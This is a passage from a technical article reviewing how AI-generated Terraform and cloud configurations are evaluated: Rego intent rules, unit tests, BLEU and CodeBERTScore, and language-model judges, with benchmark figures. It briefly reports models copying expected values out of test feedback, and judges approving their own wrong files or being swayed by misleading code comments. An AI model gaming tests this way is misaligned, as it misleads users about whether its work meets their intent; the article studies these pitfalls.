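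The example configuration would also fail this test because it takes the password from `var.db_password`. A model could pass by writing a default password into the file, but that would make the configuration worse. The tester can fix this by supplying variable values before running the plan.

A correct file can also stop working without being edited, because providers remove and rename attributes between versions. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati et al., December 2025) ran IaC-Eval's own reference answers before testing any model, and only 89% passed `terraform init` and 59% passed `terraform plan`. Some of the failing answers had syntax errors or missing files from the start, while others used settings that had since become obsolete.

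### Errors that the checks catch and errors that they miss

After repairing the reference answers, Nekrasov and colleagues gave the 458 tasks to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They called a script technically valid if it passed `init` and `plan`. They used the emulator LocalStack in place of AWS and never ran `apply`, so a valid script is one that Terraform could plan, but it might not deploy. Of the 458 scripts, 170 were technically valid, and 124 of those also satisfied the benchmark's intent rules.

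The other 288 scripts produced 774 error messages, with as many as 17 in a single script. Schema errors made up 94.5% of them:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Attribute that the resource does not allow | 326 |
| Required attribute missing | 140 |
| Nested block that the resource does not allow | 104 |
| Required nested block missing | 64 |
| Resource type that does not exist | 44 |
| All other errors | 96 |

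Only 12 errors, 1.5%, broke the rules of Terraform's language. GPT-4o more often made up attributes. Nekrasov and colleagues searched the AWS provider's change log for the 326 disallowed attributes and found that just 17 had ever been valid, so out-of-date training data explains few of these errors.

The most common intent error, in 14 of 42 cases, was a valid resource of the wrong kind. In one case, the prompt specified a "serverless" cluster of Amazon's managed Kafka service (Kafka passes streams of messages between programs), but GPT-4o wrote an ordinary cluster. The prompt contributed to the error by also specifying three broker nodes, which users can't configure in the serverless version. Another 10 cases used outdated resources that Terraform still accepted.

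Since most technical errors came from not having the schema right, Nekrasov and colleagues supplied it. In the simplest version, they added the five most relevant passages of provider documentation to each prompt. In a second version, they stored the schema and documentation as a graph, looked up the relevant resources and listed their attributes. Later versions also selected optional attributes and examples that resembled the request. The retrieval experiments used 457 tasks:

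| Added to the prompt | Technically valid | Share of valid scripts that matched intent | Valid scripts that did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.2% | 72.9% | 46 |
| Passages of documentation | 70.2% | 74.8% | 81 |
| Facts from the graph | 80.3% | 72.8% | 100 |
| Graph, with matching optional attributes | 84.2% | 74.0% | 100 |
| The same, with descriptions rewritten by a model | 83.2% | 75.3% | 94 |

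(The paper's abstract gives 75.3% as the rate of technical validity, but in its results this is the intent rate.)

Nekrasov and colleagues call this pattern the "correctness-congruence gap". Documentation roughly doubled the share of valid scripts, but about a quarter of the valid scripts still did not do what the prompt asked. A user who trusts a successful plan gets far more usable files, but with the graph the number of wrong files they get also rises from 46 to about 100.

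The flat percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because each row covers a different set of scripts. With documentation, GPT-4o produces valid scripts for tasks it would otherwise have failed, and these tasks may be harder to get right in other ways too. A fairer comparison uses only tasks on which both methods produced a valid script, of which there were 134 for the simple documentation method. Among the tasks where only one of the two scripts matched the user's intent, it was the one written with documentation 2.67 times as often, a statistically significant difference. The basic graph brought no significant improvement, perhaps because it focused on required attributes, while users' requests often concern optional ones.

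Jouini's results allow a check on newer models, because they separate failures by stage:

| Model and method | Failed `validate` | Failed `plan` | Failed intent rules | Passed all | Passed intent rules, of those planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 | 81% |
| GPT-4o with documentation tools | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 | 94% |

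The intent rate among planned configurations did not change between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but where the failures occurred did. For Qwen, a small open model, `validate` and `plan` caught 151 of 160 failures. For GPT-5.4 they caught 42 of 70, so 40% of its failures were in files that Terraform could plan. As models learn the schema, these checks catch a smaller share of the failures. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the share may have fallen further.

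The last row suggests that the gap isn't fixed. The intent rate rose to 94% when GPT-4o could look up documentation as it worked, instead of receiving a selection in advance. The tasks and rules differ from those of Nekrasov and colleagues, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, and some of the intent failures in both studies come from faulty benchmark rules. Still, an agent that can look things up seems able to improve on both measures.

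## Testing the configuration against written intent rules

A plan lists what Terraform would create, so once someone has turned the request into rules, a program can check the plan against them. IaC-Eval and the studies built on it write these rules in Rego, a language for rules over structured data, and evaluate them with the program Open Policy Agent (OPA). Companies typically use OPA to enforce the same security or compliance policy on every configuration, but Kon and colleagues used it to check one configuration against one request.

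### A rule for seven-day backups

Whoever writes the rule has to decide which part of the plan would show that the requirement holds. RDS already takes backups every day, so for "daily backups kept seven days" the relevant setting is the database's `backup_retention_period`. Terraform can export a saved plan as JSON. Cut down to the parts that matter here, the export looks like this:

```json
{
  "resource_changes": [
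    {
      "address": "aws_db_instance.main",
      "type": "aws_db_instance",
      "change": {
        "actions": ["create"],
        "after": { "engine": "postgres", "backup_retention_period": 7 }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The list `resource_changes` has one entry per resource, and `after` holds the settings the resource would have once Terraform has applied the plan. This Rego rule tests the retention period:

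```rego
package intent

import rego.v1

default allow := false

allow if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  r.change.after.backup_retention_period == 7
}
```

Here `input` is the exported plan. The lines between the braces are conditions, and `allow` becomes true if OPA finds an entry `r` that satisfies all of them. Otherwise `allow` keeps its default value, false.

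The security groups and subnets in the example's full plan fail the type condition. The database satisfies it and has a retention period of 7, so `allow` is true and the configuration passes. If the agent had written `backup_retention_period = 1`, the database would fail the requirement that the period equal 7, and `allow` would stay false because the plan contains no other database. The rule would catch this error, which the parser, `terraform validate` and `terraform plan` all miss.

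The same rule gives less reliable answers on other plans:

| Database in the plan | Result | Compared with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Retention of 7, set through a variable | Accepts | Right |
| No retention line, so the value is unknown until apply | Rejects | Right, because the default is shorter than seven days |
| The site's database with 1, and an unrelated one with 7 | Accepts | False accept |
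| Retention of 30 | Rejects | Depends on why the user said seven |
| An Aurora cluster with 7 | Rejects | False reject |

The rule gives the wrong result in the case with two databases because any database with seven-day backups satisfies it. A stricter rule requiring seven days for every database in the plan would reject a correct configuration if an existing database, which the plan lists even though Terraform would leave it unchanged, keeps its backups for 14 days. A precise rule would have to identify the site's own database, but the request doesn't name it.

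Missing values are another trap. Many policy authors write rules the other way round, as a list of things to forbid:

```rego
deny if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  r.change.after.backup_retention_period != 7
}
```

This behaves differently when the agent leaves out the retention line, even though it looks equivalent. Terraform omits unknown values from `after`, so OPA has nothing to compare with 7. In Rego, a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false, so the condition fails. `deny` therefore never becomes true, the configuration passes, and AWS creates a database with less than a week of backups.

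Rules about how resources relate, such as whether the database uses the group `db`, have to follow the references in the configuration part of the export, because the group's identifier is still unknown.

### IaC-Eval's tasks and rules

Each of IaC-Eval's 458 tasks consists of a request, a Rego specification, an English version of the rules and one reference configuration. More than half of the reference configurations have over four resources with over four connections between them, and the largest has 24 resources. The specifications average 37.5 lines, and the longest has 205. A model's answer counts as correct only if it produces a plan and the plan passes the specification when OPA evaluates it.

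Kon and colleagues sort their rules into three classes, which they illustrate with a database proxy (a service that lets many clients share a few database connections):

| Class | What the rules cover | In the proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Valid resources | Which resources must exist, how many, and how they depend on each other | An `aws_db_proxy` must exist |
| Optional attributes | Settings that AWS lets the user omit but the request mentions | The connection timeout must lie between 1,800 and 3,600 seconds |
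| Required attributes | Permitted values of settings that the resource can't do without | The engine family must be one that the request allows |

The rules don't test whether required attributes are present, because a configuration without them would already have failed at the plan stage.

In 2024, GPT-4 achieved a pass@1 of 19.36%, more than double the 8.93% of the next model, WizardCoder-33B. GPT-4 scored 86.6% on EvalPlus, a benchmark of short Python programs, so its performance on infrastructure lagged far behind its performance on ordinary programming at the time. On Jouini's updated version of the tasks, GPT-5.4 reached 62.4% with its first answers.

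Kon and colleagues scored the six best models on their benchmark twice, once using only Terraform's own checks and once adding the intent rules. They report that the rules removed "over ≈50% of false positives", by which they mean programs that Terraform accepted although they did not satisfy the user's intent. Since the rules were also their only measure of intent, this probably means that about half of the programs Terraform accepted failed the rules.

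Many of the original rules were wrong, so it is unclear how much of that half was really wrong. The models were also weak. In later studies with corrected rules, the intent stage rejected a smaller share of the GPT-4o configurations that Terraform could plan, about a quarter in the study by Nekrasov and colleagues and a fifth in Jouini's. Even a fifth is a high rate for files that someone might otherwise have applied. The benchmark also uses the original rules' results as ground truth when it compares other scoring methods, such as language-model judges, so errors in the rules carry over to that comparison.

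### Unit tests on a generated template

SWE-InfraBench uses ordinary software tests instead of Rego. Tarasova and colleagues built 100 tasks from 34 existing projects that use the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK). For each task, they removed a block of code from a working Python program, and the model has to write the missing code from an instruction. On average, the model receives ten files with 30,000 characters in total. One task is to create an API gateway, which receives web requests and passes them to other services. The instruction specifies the gateway's name, a path called `items` and a POST method on that path.

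The tests run the edited program, which makes them look like dynamic checks. However, they only inspect the CloudFormation template that the program generates, so they are static checks. For the database example, a test could contain this line:

```python
template.has_resource_properties(
    "AWS::RDS::DBInstance", {"BackupRetentionPeriod": 7}
)
```

The test passes if at least one database in the template has that value, so, like the Rego rule, it can miss a second database that has a different one. It also passes if the template specifies a machine size that AWS does not sell. Because the test reads the generated template, the developer can set the value through a loop, a helper function or a shared library.

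Few open-source infrastructure projects have thorough tests, so Tarasova and colleagues had to produce their own. A model, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, proposed a block to remove, an instruction and a set of tests, and human experts picked the most promising proposals. Each proposal then went through this review:

1. The tests run on the original code, which must pass.
2. A different model criticises the proposal on four points: whether the instruction covers everything the code must do, whether the tests allow other valid solutions, whether each test checks a stated requirement, and whether the tests together cover all requirements.
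3. If that model approves, another one repeats the review. Both must approve all four points.
4. The model that wrote the proposal revises it in response to any objections.
5. Human experts check the final version and change it if necessary.

Experts could also refine a proposal by hand instead of using the automated steps. The procedure addresses both kinds of error, but it checks only one by experiment, by running the tests on the original code to show that they accept one right answer. The reviewing models and experts have to judge whether the tests accept other right answers and reject wrong ones.

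The published scores are for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025:

| Model | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within two attempts, with full test output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 32% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 preview) | 29% | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 48% |

The 34% score was slightly lucky, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 28.8% over five separate attempts at each task. The two-attempt scores need more caution because full test output often contains the expected value, which a model can copy without understanding why it is needed. When the feedback contained only basic error messages and the number of tests passed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44% of the tasks, 20 percentage points less than with full output. Some of that difference probably comes from better diagnosis and some from copying, but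 the experiment doesn't separate them. Tarasova and colleagues warn that the gains may be smaller in real work, where tests can't be based on a correct template known in advance.

### Rules that reject right configurations

The best evidence of false rejects comes from Nekrasov and colleagues, who tried to reuse IaC-Eval. They reviewed its 458 rule files by hand and corrected 117 of them, about a quarter. Some contained plain errors, and others were so strict that they effectively required the reference solution's approach. The corrections also involved judgement, which they acknowledge could have introduced bias. Any rule they loosened too far would produce false accepts instead of false rejects.

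Running each rule file on its reference solution should expose the worst mistakes, but many of the published solutions no longer produced a plan to run the rules on. The rules also depended on a particular version of OPA that the documentation did not name, and some still failed after Nekrasov and colleagues moved to version 1.1.0.

Jouini rebuilt 186 of the tasks for Terraform 1.15, version 6 of the AWS provider and the current version of Rego, and revalidated every reference solution. Jouini also repaired rules that had rejected correct answers because a value was unknown until apply. Even after these repairs, GPT-5.4 failed the rules more often than the weaker models did, because more of its answers reached them. Jouini calls this "failure promotion". When a model stops making schema errors, its remaining errors and those of the benchmark appear at a later stage.

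Jouini then tested how many of the rule failures were the model's fault. GPT-4o, with access to documentation and up to three retries after errors, passed 157 of the 186 tasks. Another 14 answers passed `validate` and `plan` but failed the rules. Jouini repeated the experiment with the full text of each task's rules in the prompt, and 11 of those 14 tasks passed. According to Jouini, those rules checked for particular names, such as a storage bucket called "example", that the request had never mentioned, so GPT-4o's earlier configurations failed even though they worked.

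The other three tasks still failed, and Jouini traced all three to defective rules. Two contradicted themselves, so no configuration could satisfy them, and one looked for a value in the wrong place in the plan. (After excluding these three, Jouini gives GPT-4o's pass rate with visible rules as 96.2%, but its 173 passes out of 183 tasks make 94.5%.)

Passing after seeing the rules doesn't prove that the earlier answer was right, because the rule text could have revealed a real requirement that the model had overlooked. Jouini also did not deploy the configurations. But if the diagnosis is correct and the 14 answers were otherwise sound, GPT-4o's true success rate was 171 of 186, or 91.9%, not the measured 84.4%. Faulty rules would then account for nearly half of its 29 failures. That share grows as models improve, because the models make fewer mistakes while the rules stay the same.

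False rejects caused by names are the easiest to avoid, because the request can state the names, as the API gateway task in SWE-InfraBench does, or the rule can ignore them. False rejects of alternative designs are harder to avoid. Suppose the agent answers the example request with Aurora, Amazon's PostgreSQL-compatible database. In Terraform, an Aurora database is an `aws_rds_cluster` with one or more instances attached, and the backup retention period is set on the cluster. OPA finds no `aws_db_instance` in the plan and leaves `allow` false, even if the cluster keeps seven days of backups and spans three availability zones.

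Adding `aws_rds_cluster` to the permitted types fixes that case, provided the user accepts a compatible product as "a PostgreSQL database". The agent might also leave the database's own retention period unchanged and use AWS Backup, a separate service, to take daily copies and delete each one after seven days. Checking that design requires another rule that reads a different resource. The rule author has to anticipate each alternative for the rules to accept it.

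Rules can also reject a configuration for omitting a setting that AWS supplies by default. For example, the IaC-Eval specification for daily backups requires a preferred backup time. A configuration that sets none fails the rule, even though AWS chooses a time and still backs up the database every day.

A rule that fits one wording of a request can be wrong for another. *mirror ambig iac*, a dataset of 300 tasks on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pairs detailed requests with vaguer versions. One detailed request asks for logging of domain-name lookups and specifies a name for the zone, the resource that holds a domain's records. The vaguer version asks for a way to track lookups against "our domain". The task's list of intents requires one `aws_route53_zone` resource, which suits the detailed request. But a person who says "our domain" probably has a zone already, so a rule that followed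 the list would reject the better configuration, which adds logging to the existing zone and contains no `aws_route53_zone` resource.

Faulty rules can distort training as well as scores. *TerraFormer* (Jana, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models with feedback from policy checks on the configurations they generate. Training on rules that accept only `aws_db_instance` could teach a model to avoid clusters, even when a cluster would suit the user.

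### Rules that accept wrong configurations

IaC-Eval's treatment of access policies is the clearest false accept. An access role in AWS determines what a service or person may do. Kon and colleagues found it impractical to specify every supporting resource in detail, so any role policy that isn't empty satisfies their rules, including this one:

```json
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "*", "Resource": "*" }
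```

The policy permits every action on every resource in the account. A user who needed a proxy to read one database password would not want to grant that much access, but the rule gives this policy the same result as one that only allows reading that password.

*LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models wrote AWS access policies from descriptions. The policies tended to permit too much, and many were "incomparable" to the correct ones, meaning each allowed something the other did not. Imprecise prompts caused much of this. A rule that only checks for the necessary permissions would accept a policy that allows everything, so a better rule would have to list what the policy may permit and reject everything else.

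The security group in the database example raises a similar problem. A rule might check the inbound entries inside the `aws_security_group` block and require each one to reference the web servers' group. But Terraform also lets an agent write an inbound entry as a separate `aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule` resource. If such a resource opens port 5432 to the whole internet, the rule still accepts the configuration because it doesn't check that resource type. Overlooking an alternative like this causes a false reject when the rule requires something to exist, but a false accept when the rule prohibits something. The false accept is more dangerous because nothing alerts the user.

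False accepts also happen when a rule tests a stand-in for the real requirement. Suppose the backup-time rule is reused for an ordinary RDS database, where the attribute is `backup_window`. A configuration could set a backup time of 3 a.m. and a retention period of 0. Because `backup_window` is present, the rule accepts a database with no automated backups.

The studies say much less about how often false accepts happen than about false rejects. Jouini's experiment examined the 14 answers that failed the rules, but counting false accepts would require a similar review of the 157 that passed. Researchers are more likely to recheck a rejected answer that seems right than an accepted one. The measured success rates could therefore be too high or too low, and correcting only the false rejects would raise them.

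One way to find false accepts is to take a configuration that meets the request, change one thing so that it no longer does, and run the rules again. In the example, the tester might cut the retention period to one day, turn off the standby, or open the database port to every address. If the altered configuration still passes, the rules have a gap. This takes little work because each change needs only a new plan, but it finds only the gaps that the tester thought to check for.

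### Who writes the rules

Compiling IaC-Eval, including its requests and reference configurations, took 1,720 hours, or just under four hours per task. The people who wrote the tasks had to know AWS well and be able to write both Terraform's language and Rego. For SWE-InfraBench, where models produced the first drafts, an engineer could complete about five tasks a day, and the project employed tens of cloud practitioners.

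Writing rules by hand is reasonable for a benchmark that many people will use. It makes little sense for a single request, because an expert who can write correct rules for a database could read the database's configuration in a few minutes. Hand-written rules are worth the effort when the same requirement recurs. Kon and colleagues expect their rules to serve as templates for new tasks, and a company can write "every production database keeps at least seven days of backups" once and apply it to everything its agents produce. However, such a rule expresses the company's standing policy, so it covers only the part of a request that the company anticipated.

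For everything else, a model has to write the rules. *ARPaCCino* (2025) presents a system for Terraform that turns a plain-language policy into Rego rules, runs them on a configuration, and revises the configuration until it passes. The paper's evidence is a worked example, which shows that the process can run from start to finish but not how often the rules are right.

IaC-Eval and similar benchmarks start from a detailed request that an expert wrote, and test whether a model can turn it into a configuration. They don't measure the earlier step of recovering the specification. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) treats that step as a separate source of error, because the recovered specification can be wrong even if the model then implements it perfectly.

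Research on other kinds of software suggests that models can write good specifications in favourable circumstances. Lahiri cites an experiment on several large Java projects in which model-written conditions on what a function must return caught one in eight real bugs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a much stronger result, with generated specifications logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 of 110 programs in Dafny, a language whose compiler can prove that code meets its specification.

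The Dafny models had help from test cases, which an infrastructure agent usually lacks. Some test cases recorded correct results, and others stated wrong results that the specification must not allow. In some failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the verifier proved that the code met the specification, and only the tests showed that the specification was too weak or missed a requirement. Dafny programs also have precise inputs and outputs, while a requirement such as "survives the loss of one availability zone" leaves the model to choose what to measure.

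Models write worse specifications when they can see faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with C programs by giving models a requirement and an implementation that was sometimes wrong. The models wrote a specification that was both valid and consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the wrong implementations. Many of the other specifications failed verification, which would warn a user of a problem, but in the more serious cases the wrong code passed.

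Such a false accept can happen because the specification is too weak, or because the model copied the code's mistake into it. Copying accounted for over half of the false accepts with each of the three models tested, and for 82% with GPT-5.5. This is a reason to write infrastructure rules before the configuration exists, or at least without showing the configuration to the model that writes the rules. If an agent sets the retention period to 1 and then writes a rule from its own file, the rule may well require 1.

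Hiding the file doesn't help if the model misreads the request the same way twice. Suppose a model misreads one request in ten. If the rules came from an independent reading with the same error rate, the rules and the configuration would both be wrong for at most one request in a hundred. If the rules always repeated the configuration's misreading, both would be wrong for ten in a hundred, and the check would catch none of them. Real models fall between these two cases. Using a different model for the rules may help, but all six models that Councilman and colleagues tried misread their file-copying request in the same way.

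A model can also test its own rules. VeriSpecGen, the system in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026), splits a description into separate requirements. For each requirement, it writes tests using valid examples that the specification must accept and invalid inputs or outputs that it must reject. The system records which requirement each test belongs to, so when a test fails, it can revise only the responsible part of the specification.

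For the database, an accepting test would be a plan with seven days of backups, and a rejecting test would be a plan with one day. Adding an Aurora cluster to the accepting tests would expose the rule that recognises only `aws_db_instance`. The tests and rules both come from the model's interpretation of the request, so the tests can show that a rule implements that interpretation but not that the interpretation matches what the user wanted.

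*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system that translates written access policies into Rego. The system compiles each rule with OPA, checks it for common mistakes with Regal, and returns any errors to the model. It also denies access by default and prohibits certain patterns that would allow any request no rule denies. Both measures guard against the kind of false accept that a missing retention value causes.

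The system then generates test cases. Models often leave out a field the rule needs when they write a test that the rule should accept, so the system reads the required fields and values from the generated rule and adds them to the test. This prevents failures caused by an incomplete test, but it also hides rules that are too strict. If a rule for the database wrongly required the name "example", the system would add that name to the test, and the rule would pass. The test has to be based on the request alone to catch this mistake.

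Users can catch some errors that tests can't if they can read the rules. Few people could review the Rego rule for backups, but most could respond to "Every new database keeps its backups for exactly seven days; a longer period counts as an error." A user with no privacy policy to follow might object to the second half of that sentence, and the agent could correct the rule before running it. The Rego translation can still be wrong, so the rule must still be tested on the plans that should pass and fail, even after the user agrees to the wording.

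## Similarity scores and language-model judges

Hand-written rules take hours per task and cover only what their author foresaw. Researchers have therefore also tried two methods that take less work: scoring a configuration by its similarity to a reference answer, and asking a language model whether the configuration meets the request.

### Resemblance to a reference answer

BLEU, a score that researchers devised for machine translation, measures how many of a candidate's short word sequences also occur in the reference text. It usually covers sequences of one to four words:

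BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the candidate's *n*-word sequences that the reference contains, and *BP* is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference for the database sets the engine, the standby, public access and seven days of backups, in that order. This candidate swaps the first and last lines:

```hcl
backup_retention_period = 7
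multi_az                = true
publicly_accessible     = false
engine                  = "postgres"
```

Terraform ignores the order of attributes, so it would build the same database. The next candidate keeps the reference's order but has the wrong retention period:

```hcl
engine                  = "postgres"
multi_az                = true
publicly_accessible     = false
backup_retention_period = 1
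```

Counting each name, equals sign and value as one word gives these scores:

| Candidate | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, lines swapped | 12/12 | 9/11 | 6/10 | 3/9 | 64% |
| Wrong retention period | 11/12 | 10/11 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 90% |

The wrong database gets the higher score because changing one value at the end alters only one word sequence of each length. Swapping the first and last lines changes which words are adjacent at two of the three line boundaries, so it breaks every sequence that crosses either one. The survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) notes that wrong code can also score higher than correct code in ordinary programs.

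CodeBERTScore compares meaning instead of exact words. A neural network turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that depends on its context. The score then matches each piece with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. This makes it less sensitive to renaming and reordering, but it still rates a 1 and a 7 in the same position as very similar.

Kon and colleagues calculated BLEU and CodeBERTScore for the answers in their benchmark. On average, answers that passed the intent rules differed from those that failed by only 8.3% on BLEU and 6.9% on CodeBERTScore. No cut-off could reliably separate the two groups. BLEU did rank the eight models in the same order as the rules did, so it can give some information about a model's average performance, even though it is nearly useless for judging a single file.

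Studies of other kinds of code had similar results. In a test of translation between program formats, *Beyond BLEU* (2026) found that programs scoring above 0.9 frequently failed a behavioural check, while programs below 0.7 often passed. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) found only a weak correlation between CodeBERTScore and whether code works.

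Some variants fix part of the problem. *CodeBLEU* (2020) also compares the programs' syntax and the flow of data through them. In its examples, a wrong program scores 75.43 on BLEU and a correct one 75.71, while on CodeBLEU they score 69.73 and 88.04. The added comparisons help less with a wrong retention period, which leaves the file's structure unchanged. *CloudEval-YAML* (2024), a benchmark for Kubernetes and similar files, labels its reference answers with acceptable alternatives, such as either of two Ubuntu versions. As with intent rules, someone still has to think of each alternative. The benchmark relies on unit tests to establish that a file works.

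Papers still report similarity scores, though usually alongside a stronger measure. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) lists BLEU and CodeBERTScore beside the IaC-Eval pass rate, and *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) keeps BLEU only as an auxiliary measure. Similarity scores are rarely usable outside a benchmark because they require a reference answer, and a user who had one would not need the agent's.

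### What a judge reads and returns

A language-model judge needs no reference answer. Its prompt contains the request and the configuration, and may also include a reference answer or a scoring key that lists requirements with points for each. The judge returns a verdict or a score, usually with reasons. The order matters because, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a model that has to give its score first tends to invent reasons for it afterwards.

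Kon and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge in 2024. They measured its precision, which is the share of the configurations it passed that were actually right:

precision = right configurations passed / all configurations passed

This judge's precision ranged from about 10% to 30%, depending on which model had written the answers, so roughly 70% to 90% of the configurations it passed were wrong. For example, GPT-4 passed 61.79% of its own answers, but only 19.36% satisfied the intent rules. Even if it had passed every correct answer, its precision on them could not have exceeded about 31%.

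These figures are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is several generations old, and many of the rules used as ground truth were faulty, so some of the judgments counted as mistakes were probably correct. Precision also depends on how often the generator is right. If GPT-4 passed 90% of its right answers, it must have passed about 55% of its wrong ones, which gives a precision of 28%. A judge with the same error rates reviewing answers from GPT-5.4, which solved 62.4% of the tasks in Jouini's updated benchmark, would have a precision of 73%, simply because more of the answers would be right. Users therefore need to know both error rates, because a precision figure from one generator doesn't carry over to another.

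### Newer judges and how well they agree with people

*Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests edits to existing CloudFormation, Terraform and CDK files. Each task has an initial file, a request for a change, and an expected result. A model wrote the requests and the expected results, and a judge then checked whether each edit matched the request and whether it changed anything else. The second check matters because an edit that adds a bucket might also delete a database. The judge approved 96% of the tasks.

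Human experts reviewed 60 of the samples and agreed with the judge on 55 (91.6%), but the correlation was only 0.64. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the samples are acceptable. If the experts approved 90% of them, a judge that approved every file without reading it would agree with the experts 90% of the time.

Davidson and colleagues also used a judge to score other models' edits against the expected results. The human review didn't cover those scores, but they do show that a judge measures something different from a linter. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could retry after errors, the share of its CloudFormation templates that passed cfn-lint rose from 69.3% to 98.5%, but the average judge score fell slightly, from 2.40 to 2.23.

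Zilberman, Krief and colleagues (2026), in *Config But Verify! ReGeNet*, give their judge a scoring key. Their system changes the configurations of network devices such as routers and switches, and GPT-4o judges the result. It sees the scoring key and the network before and after the change, but not the explanations that the agents wrote for their work. For a request to add three computers when the existing switch has no free ports, the key is:

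| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| A new switch in the network | 20 |
| Three computers, 10 points each | 30 |
| Correct subnet for the computers | 3 |
| Configuration of the new switch | 15 |

Zilberman and colleagues then scale the judge's total out of 68 to 100. At first, they asked the judge for one overall score without reasons. The rank correlation with human scores was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the judge and the people ranked the answers in the same order. When they had the judge score each requirement separately and briefly explain each score, the correlation rose to 0.847.

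That is a large improvement, but they developed the prompts and keys on the same ten scenarios that they used for the results, so the improvement may be smaller on new scenarios. Even if the scores rank answers well, they aren't a safe way to decide whether an answer passes. An answer that puts the computers on the wrong subnet loses only 3 points and scores 95.6, although the computers might be unable to reach anything. The key is itself a specification, so its gaps and weights affect the judge's scores. Nobody loaded the configurations onto a device or an emulator to see whether they worked.

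Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compared a judge with three cloud-security practitioners. They rated deployment scenarios, meaning the requests in a benchmark, and not the files that models wrote in response. Shaw reports agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Question about the scenario | κ among the three experts | κ between judge and expert consensus |
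|---|---|---|
| Does it contain invented details? | 0.266 | 0.640 |
| Is it plausible? | 0.391 | 0.795 |
| Is the architecture coherent? | 0.210 | 0.177 |

The judge matched the consensus on invented details in 94.4% of cases, but the kappa of 0.640 implies that about 84% agreement would be expected by chance. On architecture, it matched the consensus in only 27.8% of cases. Shaw concludes that judges can be used to check facts but not to assess architecture.

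The experts' disagreement with each other limits what any such comparison can establish. The judge's higher figures don't mean that it outperformed the experts, because the two columns use different versions of kappa and a consensus reduces the effect of individual quirks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines a related problem, which is that selecting the items people disagree on may by itself make a judge look better than people.

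*FLOWSTEP* (2026) evaluated language-model judges on steps in GitHub Actions workflows, which are YAML files that automate building and releasing software. The best judge's agreement with human ratings was 0.70, compared with 0.82 among humans. The best judges tracked human ratings only as well as word-overlap scores did, or slightly better.

Current models seem to make a different kind of mistake from GPT-4. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If this carried over to infrastructure, a pass from a judge would be fairly trustworthy, but some judges would reject many correct configurations. It may not carry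 over fully, because simulation had confirmed which modules were correct, whereas the correctness of a configuration can depend on information that is in neither the file nor the request.

### How judges go wrong

A judge can make the same mistakes as the generator. For example, a model that treats setting a backup time as enough to turn on backups will write a database with a `backup_window` and a retention period of 0, then approve the same file when it acts as judge. The scores from IaC-Eval fit this pattern. They imply that GPT-4 passed at least 53% of its own wrong answers, but at most about 37% of any other model's. Part of the difference may be because GPT-4's mistakes were subtler than those of the weaker models. As with model-written rules, using a different model as judge may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

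Comments in the file can also mislead a judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) studies six such biases in judges of code, including comments that declare the code correct or suggest that an expert wrote it. Agents often write comments of this kind without any intent to deceive:

```hcl
backup_retention_period = 1  # keep daily backups for seven days
```

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* likewise found that judges give too much credit for clean structure, good names and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. For Terraform, a simple partial remedy is to give the judge the exported plan, which contains the settings but not the comments. The plan still includes names and descriptions, so a security group called `web_servers_only` may still look safe when it allows traffic from the whole internet.

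Absent resources are harder to notice than wrong ones. A judge may find every line of a database configuration correct but overlook that the security group has no inbound rule, so the web servers can't connect. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) analysed why judges accepted wrong functions. In the largest group of errors, 37%, the judge failed to catch wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the description had explicitly requested. A scoring key helps because the judge has to look for each item in turn. Without a key, the prompt can include an instruction to list what the request needs before reading the file.

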